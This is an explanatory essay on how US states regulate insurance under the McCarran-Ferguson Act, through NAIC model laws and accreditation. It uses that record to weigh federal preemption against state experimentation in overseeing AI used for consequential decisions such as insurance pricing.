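# Federal uniformity or state experimentation in overseeing consequential AI decisions: the record of insurance regulation

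## Who regulates insurance in the United States, and what is in dispute about AI

State governments have regulated most insurance in the United States for more than 150 years, and a federal statute, the McCarran-Ferguson Act, has protected their authority since 1945. That arrangement is now part of a debate over whether one national rule or differing state rules should govern AI systems that help make consequential decisions. A consequential decision gives, denies or prices something important to a person, such as insurance, a job, credit, housing or medical care. Insurance has the longest record of states overseeing such decisions separately while trying to coordinate.

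Suppose an auto insurer has its legal home in Ohio, sells policies in twenty states and prices all of them with one statistical model, which calculates a premium from a driver's record, car, mileage and address. Although the insurer built the model in Ohio, when a driver in Virginia buys a policy, Virginia's insurance regulator can review the price, the insurer's decision to accept or refuse the driver, how its agents sold the policy and, after a crash, how it handled the claim. Rating laws are much the same in every state and require that a price not be excessive, inadequate or unfairly discriminatory. That standard comes from texts that regulators drafted together after 1945, according to *McCarran-Ferguson Act* (2024), a background page from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which state regulators write common rules and share data. Unfair discrimination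 here means treating people differently without a justification in risk, though some newer laws also cover unjustified effects on protected groups.

If Virginia's regulator rejects one of the model's variables, the insurer has to price Virginia policies without it. The other nineteen states may continue to accept the variable, and Virginia's regulator has no authority over what a driver in Ohio pays. The insurer may end up running several versions of one model.

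Policyholders in all twenty states depend on one pool of assets, so one state takes the lead in checking that the insurer can pay its claims. That is the domiciliary state, where the insurer has its legal home, which in this case is Ohio. Ohio examines the company's books, checks its reserves and capital, and takes control if it fails. The other nineteen states license the company and see its financial reports but rely heavily on Ohio's work, and the NAIC's accreditation program exists partly so that they can. Each state regulates prices, sales and claims handling for the policies sold there, and can send examiners to inspect all three in what regulators call a market conduct examination. The pricing model matters to both kinds of oversight. If it charges some drivers more than their risk justifies, each state where they live can act. If it underprices everywhere and drains the reserves,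 Ohio has to respond first.

As the Congressional Research Service notes in *Introduction to Financial Services* (2025), no federal agency regulates insurance the way the Securities and Exchange Commission regulates securities. The Treasury's Federal Insurance Office, created in 2010, can gather data but does not supervise insurers. Health insurance is the large exception to the states' primary role in regulation, because Medicare, Medicaid, the Affordable Care Act and the federal law on employee benefits all shape it.

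### How insurance came to the states

In February 1866 Virginia passed a law requiring insurers from other states to get a license, which they could do only by depositing bonds worth $30,000 to $50,000 with the state treasurer. Virginia's own insurers owed no deposit. That May Samuel Paul, a Virginia resident, became the agent of several New York fire insurers. He offered to meet every requirement except the bonds, did not get a license, sold a policy anyway and received a $50 fine. His lawyers argued that insurance was interstate commerce, which the Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate, and that Virginia could not burden it in this way. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed in *Paul v. Virginia* (1869), holding that a policy was a simple contract of indemnity against loss and that issuing one was "not a transaction of commerce".

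The ruling upheld a state law and did not involve a federal one, but for the next 75 years most people took it to mean that Congress could not regulate insurance. Nobody put that question squarely to the Court until the 1940s, when federal prosecutors accused the South-Eastern Underwriters Association and its nearly 200 member companies of fixing fire insurance rates and agents' commissions in six southern states, and of boycotting insurers that stayed out. The insurers argued that insurance was not commerce, rather than that the Sherman Act, the main federal antitrust statute, permitted such conduct. Paul's lawyers had argued the opposite for the New York companies when they were challenging a state law. Thirty-five of the 48 states filed briefs on the insurers' side.

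The insurers lost in *United States v. South-Eastern Underwriters Association* (1944), where Justice Hugo Black described an industry "not separated into 48 distinct territorial compartments". Only 18 of the accused companies had a home office in any of the six states in the case, while 127 had theirs in New York, Pennsylvania or Connecticut. Black wrote that a home office's decisions about risks and premiums concerned people far beyond its own state. Advocates of a national rule could make the same argument about a pricing model today. But Black also acknowledged that the Court had long let each state regulate and tax out-of-state insurers selling within its borders. His opinion established that Congress could regulate insurance across state lines, but did not establish that only Congress could do so.

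The decision alarmed state officials because federal law can displace state law, which is called preemption. The Constitution's Supremacy Clause makes federal law supreme over conflicting state law, and *Federal Preemption* (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes, 2023) describes how this happens. Express preemption occurs when a federal statute or regulation explicitly overrides state law. Field preemption occurs when federal regulation is so pervasive, or the federal interest so dominant, that it leaves no room for the states, as with nuclear safety. Conflict preemption occurs when a company cannot obey both laws, or when the state law obstructs Congress's goals. Congress can also spare certain state laws by including a savings clause. The authority to preempt must always come from Congress; a president cannot displace state law by order alone, as the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell noted in *Dec. 2025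 Executive Order on AI and Implications for State Insurance Regulation* (2026).

After 1944 the states faced two dangers. The Sherman Act might preempt state laws that let insurers set rates together. Chief Justice Harlan Stone, dissenting, counted at least five states that would lose such laws. Courts might also strike down other state insurance laws under the dormant Commerce Clause, which bars states from unduly burdening interstate commerce even where Congress has passed no law. The Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae Supporting Respondents*, filed in a later case, traces each part of the McCarran-Ferguson Act to one of these dangers.

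The NAIC proposed the bill, Senators Pat McCarran and Homer Ferguson sponsored it, and President Franklin Roosevelt signed it in March 1945. Its text now forms the chapter *Regulation of Insurance* (2023) of the United States Code. Congress declared state regulation and taxation of insurance to be in the public interest and provided that its own silence should not be read as a barrier to either, which removed the dormant Commerce Clause as an obstacle. It also gave the states about three years before federal antitrust law would generally apply to insurance. From June 30, 1948, the Sherman Act, the Clayton Act and the Federal Trade Commission Act would apply, but only "to the extent that such business is not regulated by State Law". Boycotts and coercion were never exempt. States therefore had a reason to regulate, since federal antitrust law would apply wherever they did not. Congress narrowed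 the exemption in 2021, when it made the antitrust laws apply to health insurers, with exceptions for activities such as pooling past loss data.

### The reverse-preemption test

The best-known part of the Act, section 2(b), turns ordinary preemption around. No federal statute "shall be construed to invalidate, impair, or supersede" a state law passed to regulate or tax insurance, unless the federal statute "specifically relates to the business of insurance". Lawyers call this reverse preemption. In *Humana Inc. v. Forsyth* (1999) the U.S. Supreme Court laid out what has to be true before a state insurance law prevails:

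1. The federal statute does not specifically relate to the business of insurance.
2. The state enacted its own law for the purpose of regulating the business of insurance.
3. Applying the federal statute would invalidate, impair or supersede the state law.

If any of these fails, the Act gives the state law no special protection.

Congress can remove the protection at any time by passing a law that "specifically relates" to insurance. The NAIC writes that Congress must mention insurance in a bill and affirmatively state that the legislation applies to it, but the Act requires only that the law specifically relate to insurance. In *Barnett Bank v. Nelson* (1996), the Court held that a 1916 statute letting national banks in small towns sell insurance met this condition.

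The purpose condition concerns the state law. In *Department of Treasury v. Fabe* (1993), the U.S. Supreme Court applied it to an Ohio statute on who gets paid first when an insurer fails. The Court held that the statute qualified to the extent that it protected policyholders, because paying claims is part of performing insurance contracts. Rules on pricing should qualify easily. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, placed ratemaking at the core of the business of insurance in *Legal Principles Defining the Scope of the Federal Antitrust Exemption for Insurance* (2005), though in the context of antitrust. A broad state AI law that covers hiring, lending and housing as well as insurance is a harder case, because an opponent could argue that its purpose is to regulate AI rather than insurance.

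Most of the argument in *Humana* was about the word "impair". Under their Nevada group health plan, Mary Forsyth and other members were to pay 20 percent of hospital charges above a deductible, and the insurer was to pay 80 percent. They alleged that the hospital, which belonged to the insurer's corporate parent, secretly discounted only the insurer's share. In an example from the Department of Justice, on a $5,000 bill with an 89 percent discount, the insurer paid $550 and the patient paid $1,000, nearly 65 percent of what the hospital actually charged. The members sued under RICO, the federal racketeering statute, which allows triple damages. Humana answered that Nevada had its own insurance fraud laws with their own penalties, and that McCarran-Ferguson barred the federal remedy.

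A unanimous Court let the suit go ahead. It held that RICO did not invalidate Nevada's laws, which would mean making them ineffective without replacing them, or supersede them, which would mean displacing them with a substitute. On "impair", the Court held that a general federal statute applies to insurers if it does not directly conflict with state regulation, frustrate a declared state policy or interfere with the state's administrative regime. It rejected both the reading that the Act gives the whole field to the states and the reading that federal law applies whenever it does not directly conflict with state law. Nevada already prohibited this kind of fraud, its courts could award punitive damages larger than the damages available under RICO, and the state had filed no brief objecting to the suit.

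Insurers are subject to general federal statutes like everyone else, and the Act only stops those statutes from displacing or undermining state insurance law. A general federal law that added duties for AI could therefore often apply to insurers alongside state law. A general moratorium on state AI rules would instead displace state law, which is why the NAIC (2025) told congressional leaders that state insurance rules might survive one, after a period of legal uncertainty.

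### The NAIC, model laws and model bulletins

The NAIC is a nonprofit association run by the chief insurance regulators of the 50 states, the District of Columbia and five territories. It cannot license insurers, fine them or make law. Its staff supply data and expertise, organize peer reviews and coordinate supervision among the states. The NAIC also advocates for state regulation, so it is an interested party when it praises that system. In a press release, *‘McCarran-Ferguson Restoration Act’ Reaffirms State-Based Insurance Regulation* (2026), it welcomed Representative Troy Downing's bill to abolish the Federal Insurance Office.

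The NAIC cannot legislate, so it drafts model laws and model bulletins for states to adopt. A model law binds no one until a state legislature passes it, and a legislature can change, delay or ignore it. The Congressional Research Service warns that enactment can be slow and uncertain. A model bulletin is much easier for a state to adopt, because an insurance commissioner can issue it without a legislative vote, as guidance on what existing law already requires. The NAIC chose a model bulletin for AI in 2023.

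A bulletin can be issued quickly, but it has less legal force than a statute. It can explain how the regulator reads the unfair discrimination statute and what records examiners will ask to see, but it cannot create a duty that the statute does not support, and an insurer can contest the reading in court. The use of a bulletin may also matter for reverse preemption. Section 2(b) protects a law "enacted by any State", so a bulletin's best claim to protection probably rests on the statutes it interprets.

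### What is in dispute about AI

Insurers use AI in underwriting (choosing whom to cover and on what terms), pricing, claims, fraud detection and utilization management (reviewing whether a health plan will pay for a treatment). *Artificial Intelligence and State Insurance Regulation* (Sonnichsen, Oppenheim and Dunne, 2026), a brief for the NAIC, argues that insurers have the same obligations under state insurance law whether a person, an algorithm or an outside vendor made the decision. On that view, Virginia's regulator can question the auto insurer's model without an AI statute. The dispute is over what states may add to existing law for insurers, employers, lenders and landlords, and whether Congress should stop them.

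Some of the added laws govern how companies develop AI models, while others govern how anyone uses a model to make decisions about people. Bloomberg Government, in *Trump AI Framework Irks State Lawmakers Fearing Weaker Rules* (2026), contrasted the safety requirements that California and New York placed on AI developers in 2025 with a 2024 Colorado law requiring notice when AI plays a part in consequential decisions.

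Federal proposals often treat AI development and AI use differently. The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) would bar states from regulating AI development, on the ground that it is inherently interstate and bears on foreign policy and national security. States could still regulate use, but should not "unduly burden" the use of AI for something that would be lawful without it, and they would keep their general fraud and consumer protection laws. The Great American AI Act, a draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026, is narrower. For three years, it would override state laws that specifically target model development, but not those on use or deployment, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*. Jung (2026), in *Compromise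 Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, counts that limit among the draft's concessions to the states. Virginia could keep reviewing the auto insurer's prices under the draft. Earlier moratorium drafts did not distinguish between development and use, and the NAIC complained that their definitions of an automated decision system were broad enough to cover the ordinary spreadsheets that insurers use to set rates.

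The American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* notes that development and use are hard to separate in practice. The auto insurer both trains its pricing model and uses it. If a state required it to test the training data for bias before filing its rates, a court could treat the requirement as a rule about building models or as a rule about pricing policies. Colorado's 2024 law, since revised, imposed a duty of reasonable care on both developers and users. For an insurer, reverse preemption might resolve doubt about how to classify a rule in the state's favor. Employers, lenders and landlords are not covered by an equivalent of the McCarran-Ferguson Act, so state rules on their algorithms depend on the ordinary law of preemption.

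## The case for one national rule and the case for state experiments

Much of the argument over whether Congress should override state AI rules, in insurance or elsewhere, is about how governments find out which rules work.

### The case for uniformity

President Donald Trump made the best-known version of the case for one national rule in his executive order of December 11, 2025, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). He wrote that state-by-state regulation creates "a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes" that makes compliance harder, "particularly for start-ups", and objected that some states regulate beyond their own borders. He also accused states of pushing companies to build ideological bias into their models. His example was Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, which he said might force a model to produce false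 results to avoid unequal effects on protected groups. He argued that American companies were in a race with foreign adversaries and could win only without cumbersome regulation. According to Security Management's *Trump Signs AI Executive Order, Attempting to Penalize States' Regulatory Efforts*, he warned in a separate statement that without "one Federal Standard" China "will easily catch us".

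Sponsors of federal bills have made a milder version of the same case. In Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026), Representative Jay Obernolte said that a "clear federal framework" would promote innovation, protect Americans and keep the country in the lead. A month later, in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), he promised developers "clear rules of the road". The second bill covers companies that build the most advanced models, so the case for it does not necessarily apply to an insurer that prices car policies.

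Among insurers, the clearest support for a single national rule has come from America's Health Insurance Plans (AHIP), the health insurers' trade group. Recamara (2025), in *Insurers and states split over Trump AI preemption order*, reported that AHIP expected a consistent national framework to reduce regulatory burden and cost. AHIP wanted high-level rules scaled to risk, and it cautioned against broad outside audits and against letting private parties sue. It was therefore asking for a light rule as well as a uniform one. A strict national rule would save insurers the cost of complying with different state rules but give AHIP little else that it asked for. Three large trade groups for property and life insurers did not answer Recamara's requests for comment, so AHIP's position may not represent the whole industry.

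Trump's order gives no dollar figure for the burden of complying with state AI rules. The White House pointed to more than 1,000 AI-related bills in state legislatures, a count that HSToday's *White House Issues Executive Order to Establish National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* repeats. But a company has to comply with a bill only if it becomes law and covers what the company does. The number of different rules that apply to one company would be a better measure of the burden.

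The complaint about states reaching beyond their borders is partly about democracy. If a company finds it cheapest to follow a large state's strict rule everywhere, that state's voters gain influence over people who had no say in the rule. Gerken and Dawson's *Living Under Someone Else's Law* defends such spillovers as an essential part of democracy. One of its examples is a Vermont law requiring labels on genetically modified food sold in the state, even if the producer had no facilities there. The complaint is stronger for some kinds of rules than others. A state's limit on car insurance prices applies only within that state, but a rule about how to train a model is harder to confine to one state because a company usually trains the model once and uses it in many.

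The competitiveness argument is also weaker for insurers than for AI developers, because a foreign insurer selling in Virginia would have to follow Virginia's rules too. State rules could still slow the adoption of useful tools, but that would hurt American policyholders and insurers more than it would hurt the country's ability to compete with China.

### The case for state rules

Four officers of the NAIC, all state insurance regulators, argued in Route Fifty's *Stopping federal moratorium empowers states to continue robust, tailored AI oversight* (2025) that state regulators "know their local markets best". They objected mainly that the ten-year moratorium the House had passed that year would have removed state oversight and "replaced it with nothing". By then, they noted, 24 states had adopted the NAIC's model bulletin on AI and four other jurisdictions had taken similar steps.

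In late 2025, Republican and Democratic attorneys general from 35 states and the District of Columbia made a similar argument. They told congressional leaders that blocking state laws before Congress had set a standard "risks disastrous consequences for our communities", according to Insurance Journal's *Dozens of State Attorneys General Urge Congress Not to Block AI Laws*. They also offered to work with Congress on a substantive effort.

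The National Council of Insurance Legislators (NCOIL), an association of state lawmakers who work on insurance, made the fullest case for state regulation in its *Resolution Affirming U.S. State-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in Insurance* (2026). It argued that the states already have the authority, expertise and means of enforcement to oversee insurers' AI, and that constituents have been asking for safeguards. It also urged states to coordinate and harmonize their efforts while "preserving state flexibility to address local market conditions". NCOIL therefore agrees with the White House that consistency has value, but it thinks the states should produce it.

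Both sides claim to offer certainty. Trump wanted to spare companies fifty conflicting state standards. The NAIC replied, in a statement that the law firm Foley & Lardner summarized, that his order "introduces legal uncertainty", which might delay business decisions and investment.

The argument from deadlock would no longer apply if Congress passed a protective national standard, as the attorneys general more or less conceded. The argument from local knowledge would remain, but it is stronger for reviewing prices than for testing models for bias. Hurricane exposure, traffic and hospital markets differ from place to place, so a local regulator may spot a bad price that a national one would miss, but the statistics of bias testing are the same in every state. The states' record on speed is mixed. The bulletin spread quickly, but Recamara found the NAIC still debating in December 2025 whether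 to draft a model law on AI, which many regulators and companies called premature.

Both sides also have interests at stake. AHIP's members would pay the compliance costs, and the NAIC and NCOIL would lose authority under a federal rule.

### Brandeis's laboratory

The states' defenders also argue that fifty governments trying different rules will learn more than a single government would. They usually quote Justice Louis Brandeis's dissent in *New State Ice Co. v. Liebmann* (1932). Oklahoma had required anyone who wanted to make and sell ice to get a certificate from a state commission, which could refuse if existing companies already met the demand. A licensed company sued a newcomer who had started without a certificate, and the Supreme Court struck down the requirement as a violation of the Fourteenth Amendment. Brandeis thought the Court should have let Oklahoma try. He wrote that it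 was a happy feature of the federal system that "a single courageous State may, if its citizens choose ...".

Brandeis argued in his dissent that federal courts should not stop a state from experimenting, and the case did not involve Congress. He also wrote that there must be power "in the States and the nation" to experiment. Hot Air's *Republicans should stop promoting "laboratories of democracy"* (2015) quotes that line against conservatives who use the dissent to defend state power. Oklahoma's law was not much of an experiment, since it shielded existing ice makers from competition and included no plan for checking whether the public benefited.

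Brandeis added that a state could experiment "without risk to the rest of the country". Callander and Harstad (2013), in *Experimentation in Federal Systems*, respond that the experiment may not benefit the rest of the country either, because other states may learn nothing they can use. Cai and Treisman (2007), in *Political decentralization and policy experimentation*, object that experimenting does not require independent states, because a central government can try different policies in different regions. Congress could, for example, pay a few states to test rival methods of auditing insurers' models.

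### Why a state might wait

Rose-Ackerman's *Risk Taking and Reelection* (1980) began the formal study of why states may experiment too little. Politicians who back an untested policy risk blame if it fails, while politicians elsewhere can wait and copy it if it succeeds. Those who want to be reelected therefore have reason to let others go first, which economists call free-riding.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a state could try a new method of detecting bias in insurers' pricing models for $12 million in staff, data and lawsuits. The method has a one-in-four chance of working, and if it works it is worth $20 million to each state that uses it. The state's expected gain is a quarter of $20 million, or $5 million, so it would lose $7 million on average and declines. But all fifty states could use a working method, and their combined expected gain is $250 million, more than twenty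 times the cost.

Now suppose a working method is worth $60 million to each state. The expected gain rises to $15 million, so a state on its own would try the method and expect to come out $3 million ahead. But if a neighbor tries it first, the state can expect the same $15 million without spending anything. Each state would therefore rather let another go first, and if they all wait, nobody tries the method.

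Paying the pioneer state can solve the problem. In the $20 million case, the other 49 states could cover its $7 million shortfall for about $143,000 each, or Congress could cover it with a grant. The example leaves out the cost of copying the method, differences in its value to each state, what everyone might learn from a failure, and the fact that a governor may care about votes rather than dollars.

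States do innovate despite the incentive to free-ride. One reason, according to Callander and Harstad, is that the more a state differs from its neighbors, the less useful their experiments are to it and the more reason it has to run its own.

### Whether states copy what works

In *States as Policy Laboratories*, Volden (2006) tested whether states copy successful states, using changes that states made to the Children's Health Insurance Program between 1998 and 2001. The program gives states federal money to insure children in low-income families and leaves them many choices about how to do it. Volden paired every state with every other state in each year and checked whether the first had moved its policy toward the second's. This design can distinguish copying successful states from copying states in general, and Volden found strong evidence that states were more likely to copy the successful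 ones.

Volden also found that evidence of success mattered more for changes that lowered costs than for those that raised them, and more for changes made by legislatures than for those made by administrative agencies. Neither pattern is encouraging for AI in insurance, because consumer protections usually add costs, at least for companies, and insurance commissioners run administrative agencies. Callander and Harstad's account of the study notes that success also spread mainly between similar states.

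States could easily learn from one another in the children's program because the federal government paid most of the bill, which reduced the risk of going first, and officials could count insured children. Nobody has an equally simple count of unfair insurance decisions. Even where policies spread, similar laws may not prove that one state learned from another, because two states can reach the same answer separately. In later work, Volden and two colleagues warned that it is often hard to distinguish learning from separate decisions.

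Lawmakers may also learn the wrong lesson from other states. *Policy Diffusion among the U.S. States* (Karch 2024) distinguishes learning that a policy worked from learning that it was popular or helped its sponsors win reelection. A state could copy an AI law because it brought its author good publicity, without evidence that it made decisions fairer.

Legal scholars have also questioned whether state officials run the experiments at all. Many state legislatures have short sessions, small budgets and little expertise, so outside groups supply draft bills and research and apply political pressure. After Republicans won full control of Iowa's government in 2016, they passed a law on public-sector unions that drew heavily on a proposal from the American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group that writes bills for states. An affiliate of a network of right-leaning think tanks published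 briefs supporting the law, and Americans for Prosperity, a national libertarian group, pressed lawmakers to publicly pledge their support. Groups like these want their policy adopted wherever they have influence, and they have little reason to publicize its failures. On this view, protecting state autonomy does not by itself produce more experiments, and some experiments depend on federal programs, as the children's insurance changes did.

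The argument rests mostly on prominent partisan fights, and AI in insurance has been less partisan so far. But insurance also has an outside drafter, the NAIC. When 24 states adopt its bulletin, they are testing roughly one approach rather than 24. Comparing those states with the ones that did not adopt the bulletin could still be informative.

### Trying first and harmonizing later

Callander and Harstad asked whether a country could have both, with states experimenting separately and a central government later imposing one policy on all of them. Their paper, which reached its final form in 2015, is pure theory and uses no data. In the basic model there are two states and three stages:

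1. Each state picks a policy on a line, which might run from light to heavy regulation. Each has a favorite point on that line.
2. Each state decides whether to pay a cost *k* to develop its policy. The attempt succeeds with probability *p* and, if it does, adds 1 to the policy's value.
3. Both states see the results, and each adopts either its own policy or its neighbor's. The farther a policy is from a state's favorite point, the more it costs that state to live with it.

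One state can gain from the other's work only if its own attempt fails and its neighbor's succeeds, which happens with probability *p*(1 − *p*). The two together would therefore do best if each tried a policy somewhat closer to the other's favorite point. If a state's loss grows with the square of a policy's distance from its favorite point, each should move by *p*(1 − *p*) times the gap between their favorite points, which is never more than a quarter of the gap. States acting on their own do not make this move, because a neighbor that likes a state's policy has a reason to copy it and save *k*. To prevent copying, a state may deliberately choose something its neighbor will dislike, so states that are fairly similar can end up trying policies farther apart than their preferences.

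If a central government will choose one policy for both states once the results are in, a state that skips its experiment risks having to live under its neighbor's policy, possibly a failed one, so it has a new reason to experiment. Callander and Harstad call this a policy tournament. Callander told the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2015) that such central guidance is "exactly what's needed to unleash the full power of laboratory innovation".

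That endorsement is stronger than the mathematics supports. The tournament can be better than leaving the states alone only if experiments fail more often than they succeed and the states are alike. In the paper's numerical example, an experiment works one time in three and costs a quarter of what success is worth. Harmonizing afterwards is better only if living under the neighbor's favorite policy would reduce a state's payoff by less than an eighth of the value of a success. With *n* states and a probability *p* that each experiment works, leaving the states alone is always better once *n* is at least 1/*p*. For fifty states, the tournament could therefore be better only if each experiment had less than a 2 percent chance of working.

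In the two-state model, harmonization is the better choice if states benefit enough simply from having the same policy. Requiring a state that copies to pay the state that innovated a suitable amount can fix free-riding without harmonization. Callander and Harstad analyze the number of states and the benefit of matching separately, so their results do not show what happens when fifty states would gain a lot from a common rule.

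Strumpf (2002), in *Does Government Decentralization Increase Policy Innovation?*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about the number of local governments. In his model, centralization produces more innovation when local governments are similar or numerous, though decentralization may do better when there are several experimental policies to choose from. Strumpf's central government decides whether to experiment and takes into account what everyone would learn, while the one in Callander and Harstad's model only picks among policies that the states have already tried. Which model is closer to AI regulation depends on whether Congress or a federal agency would test rules itself. AI audits can also take many forms, which in Strumpf's model may favor decentralization.

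Even in the tournament, harmonization comes after the experiments, so a federal law that stopped states before they had tried anything would remove the chance to learn from them. Callander and Harstad also suspect that policy stagnates once it is centralized, and that the federal government returns an issue to the states when circumstances change, as it did with welfare in the 1990s. AI changes quickly, so an early and permanent national rule is riskier.

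### What each extra rule costs

Matching rules benefit companies mostly by reducing their fixed costs. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the auto insurer described earlier, which sells in twenty states, spends $400,000 a year on testing, paperwork and legal advice for each distinct AI rule, however many policies it sells. Under mutual recognition, each state keeps its own rule but accepts an insurer that satisfies the rule of the insurer's home state. Suppose the insurer then also pays $10,000 to file proof in each of the other nineteen states.

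| Arrangement | Distinct rules the insurer must meet | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Twenty different state rules | 20 | $8,000,000 |
| Twenty states sharing five rules | 5 | $2,000,000 |
| Twenty different rules with mutual recognition | 1 | $590,000 |
| One national rule | 1 | $400,000 |

The White House has a point about start-ups, because a cost of $8 million is 8 percent of revenue for an insurer that collects $100 million a year in premiums but only 0.08 percent for one that collects $10 billion. But the cost depends on how many different rules there are, and states can reduce that number without Congress. In the example, mutual recognition would save about 97 percent as much as a national rule.

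But mutual recognition lets the insurer choose its regulator. Suppose one of the twenty states has a rule that costs only $20,000 a year to meet and catches almost nothing. If the insurer moves its legal home there, its yearly cost falls to $210,000, less than under the national rule, and the stricter rules in the other nineteen states no longer affect it. Life insurers have exploited a similar gap by moving risks to captive reinsurers, affiliates that insure their own corporate group. States can guard against this by recognizing only rules that meet an agreed minimum, which is roughly what accreditation does for solvency.

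### Four questions for each case

The theory suggests what to look for in each case, from the spread of model laws to the newest rules on AI, but it does not establish whether national or state rules are better in general.

1. **Did anyone measure the outcome?** A count of states that adopted a rule shows how far it spread. To learn whether it worked, someone has to compare prices, denials, errors or insolvencies with what would have happened without it.
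2. **Did other states learn from it?** They may have copied a success or avoided a failure, but they may also have adopted the same text because a national group promoted it or Congress threatened to step in.
3. **Did costs or risks fall on other states?** Brandeis assumed they would not. An insurer that one state supervises badly can leave unpaid claims in twenty.
4. **Could firms escape the rule?** If a company can move its legal home, a contract or a risk to a more lenient state and keep the same customers, the stricter state's experiment may reveal little except how easy it was to leave.

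## What makes states adopt model laws: solvency, agent licensing and data security

The NAIC's first president pledged in 1871 to make state insurance laws uniform. In 2017, the Council of Insurance Agents & Brokers, a trade group, still called uniform requirements "unreachable" in *Insurance Producer Licensing from NARAB*. Some of the NAIC's model laws are in force in nearly every state, while legislatures have ignored others. Whether a state adopts a model law seems to depend mostly on what it loses by refusing.

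### From draft to statute

A model law usually starts in a working group of state regulators, which publishes a draft for comment. In the summer of 2026 the NAIC's privacy working group did this with a revised Privacy of Consumer Information Model Act, according to the law firm Willkie's *NAIC Report* (2026). The draft then goes through the NAIC's committees to a vote of its members. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) wrote in *Insurance Reciprocity and Uniformity* (2009) that the process often takes months or years because so many regulators with different priorities take part. After the vote, someone has to introduce the text in each state legislature.

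State legislatures often change a model law when they adopt it, because the state may already have a law on the subject or local insurers may object to a provision. The NAIC also amends its models, which leaves early adopters with an old version until their legislatures act again. On its *Model Laws* page, the NAIC describes the ability to tailor laws to residents' needs as the value of a state-based system.

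Some states' changes to model laws go well beyond tailoring. In *Insurance Regulation*, testimony to Congress for the GAO, Fogel (1993) reported that every state the NAIC had accredited by then departed from its models. Some states had omitted or reworded provisions, some had added stricter ones, and some had added provisions that appeared to defeat the model's purpose.

One of Fogel's examples concerned dividends. After the insurance group Baldwin-United failed, regulators said that the parent company had drained its insurers to pay its own debts. In 1986 the NAIC added language to its model law on insurance groups limiting the dividends an insurer could pay without a regulator's approval. In October 1991 the NAIC ruled that states had to enact that language exactly. Several states with weaker limits were already accredited, and the NAIC later called the requirement "too rigid" and accepted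 several alternatives.

Adoption counts therefore include laws that differ from one another. Even so, the gap between the most and least popular models is very large.

| Model law | What it governs | Jurisdictions with a version |
|---|---|---|
| Model Law on Examinations | Inspection of insurers' finances | All 53 with accreditation (January 2026) |
| Producer Licensing Model Act | Licenses for agents and brokers | 47 certified by the NAIC (March 2009) |
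| Insurance Data Security Model Law | Protection of customers' data | At least 28 (early 2026) |
| Market conduct model law of 2004 | Oversight of sales, pricing and claims | 1 (March 2009) |

The NAIC and NCOIL, the state legislators' association, developed the model law on market conduct together. Only one state had passed it, and NAIC officials told the GAO that this was because it would have restricted regulators' ability to oversee their own markets as they saw fit. Regulators had helped write the law but did not want it to bind them, and states faced no penalty for ignoring it. Market conduct regulation is also where a state would normally check whether a pricing model discriminates unfairly.

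### Solvency and accreditation

Several large insurers failed in the mid-1980s. Two of them left claims in more than 30 states, according to GAO's *Property and Casualty Insurance*. When an insurer fails, states charge the surviving insurers to pay its policyholders. By the end of 1987, those charges had passed $233 million for one of the two failed insurers and $221 million for the other. The GAO concluded that examining insurers every three to five years was not enough to prevent insolvency.

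A House subcommittee under Representative John Dingell opened an inquiry in May 1988. The Cato Institute's *Policyholder Runs, Life Insurance Company Failures, and Insurance Solvency Regulation* recounts that the subcommittee's report, *Failed Promises* (1990), blamed bad management, fraud and ineffective state regulation. Another Cato article called the report "sensational" but agreed that insolvencies had become more frequent and larger. The failures set off a debate about whether the federal government should take over solvency regulation.

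According to the NAIC's pamphlet *Financial Regulation Standards and Accreditation Program* (2026), the NAIC began designing its accreditation program in September 1988, four months after the congressional inquiry opened, and adopted the standards in June 1989. The formal certification program followed in June 1990. The pamphlet credits the inquiry's report, *Failed Promises*, with prompting the program, but the report came out after the standards were adopted. The prospect of federal action was apparently enough to get regulators started.

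Accreditation now works as follows:

1. **Required laws.** A state needs 22 sets of legal provisions for insurers that operate in more than one state. They cover matters such as minimum capital, reserves, examinations and the handling of failed companies. For most of them the state must have the NAIC's model or something "substantially similar". The insurance department also needs qualified staff and sound procedures.
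2. **Review.** The department evaluates itself and NAIC lawyers check the state's laws. A team of three to eight people, whom the NAIC pays, then usually spends three to five days at the department reading files and interviewing staff.
3. **Decision.** A committee of state regulators decides in a closed meeting. Accreditation lasts five years, with a shorter check every year.
4. **Sanctions.** If a state falls short, the committee can put it on probation, or suspend or revoke its accreditation. The state can appeal a suspension or revocation, and it keeps its status during the appeal.

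A state that loses accreditation keeps all its legal authority, but its examinations of insurers become less useful to other states. Every accredited state requires periodic examinations of all the insurers it licenses, and its regulator may accept another department's report instead if that department was accredited at the time of the examination. If Ohio lost its accreditation, Virginia and the 18 other states where the Ohio auto insurer sells policies could no longer use that provision to accept Ohio's new reports, and each might examine the company itself. By 1993 some states had passed laws that, with certain exceptions, barred their regulators from accepting unaccredited states' reports starting in January 1994.

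Insurers based in a state that lost accreditation would bear most of the cost of duplicate examinations. They therefore have a reason to lobby their legislature for the required laws, including laws they might otherwise oppose. Although the NAIC cannot punish a legislature, this gives it influence through companies that the legislature listens to.

Fogel doubted that this would last. The NAIC could not force any state to adopt its standards, it kept adding new ones, and some legislators and regulators were resisting. By June 1993 the NAIC had accredited only 19 states. But the program did succeed in getting laws passed. The number of accredited states rose to 47, plus the District of Columbia, by August 2001, according to GAO's *Insurance Regulation* (2001), and by January 2026 all fifty states, the District, Puerto Rico and the U.S. Virgin Islands were accredited.

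Few jurisdictions are known to have lost accreditation. The NAIC suspended New York's accreditation in March 1993 because the state, one of the first to be accredited, had not enacted several required laws or rules. At the same meeting, the committee considered withdrawing accreditation from Florida and Wisconsin but did not. The GAO could not learn why because the NAIC said nobody had kept minutes. Tennessee lost its accreditation in March 2000 and regained it that September.

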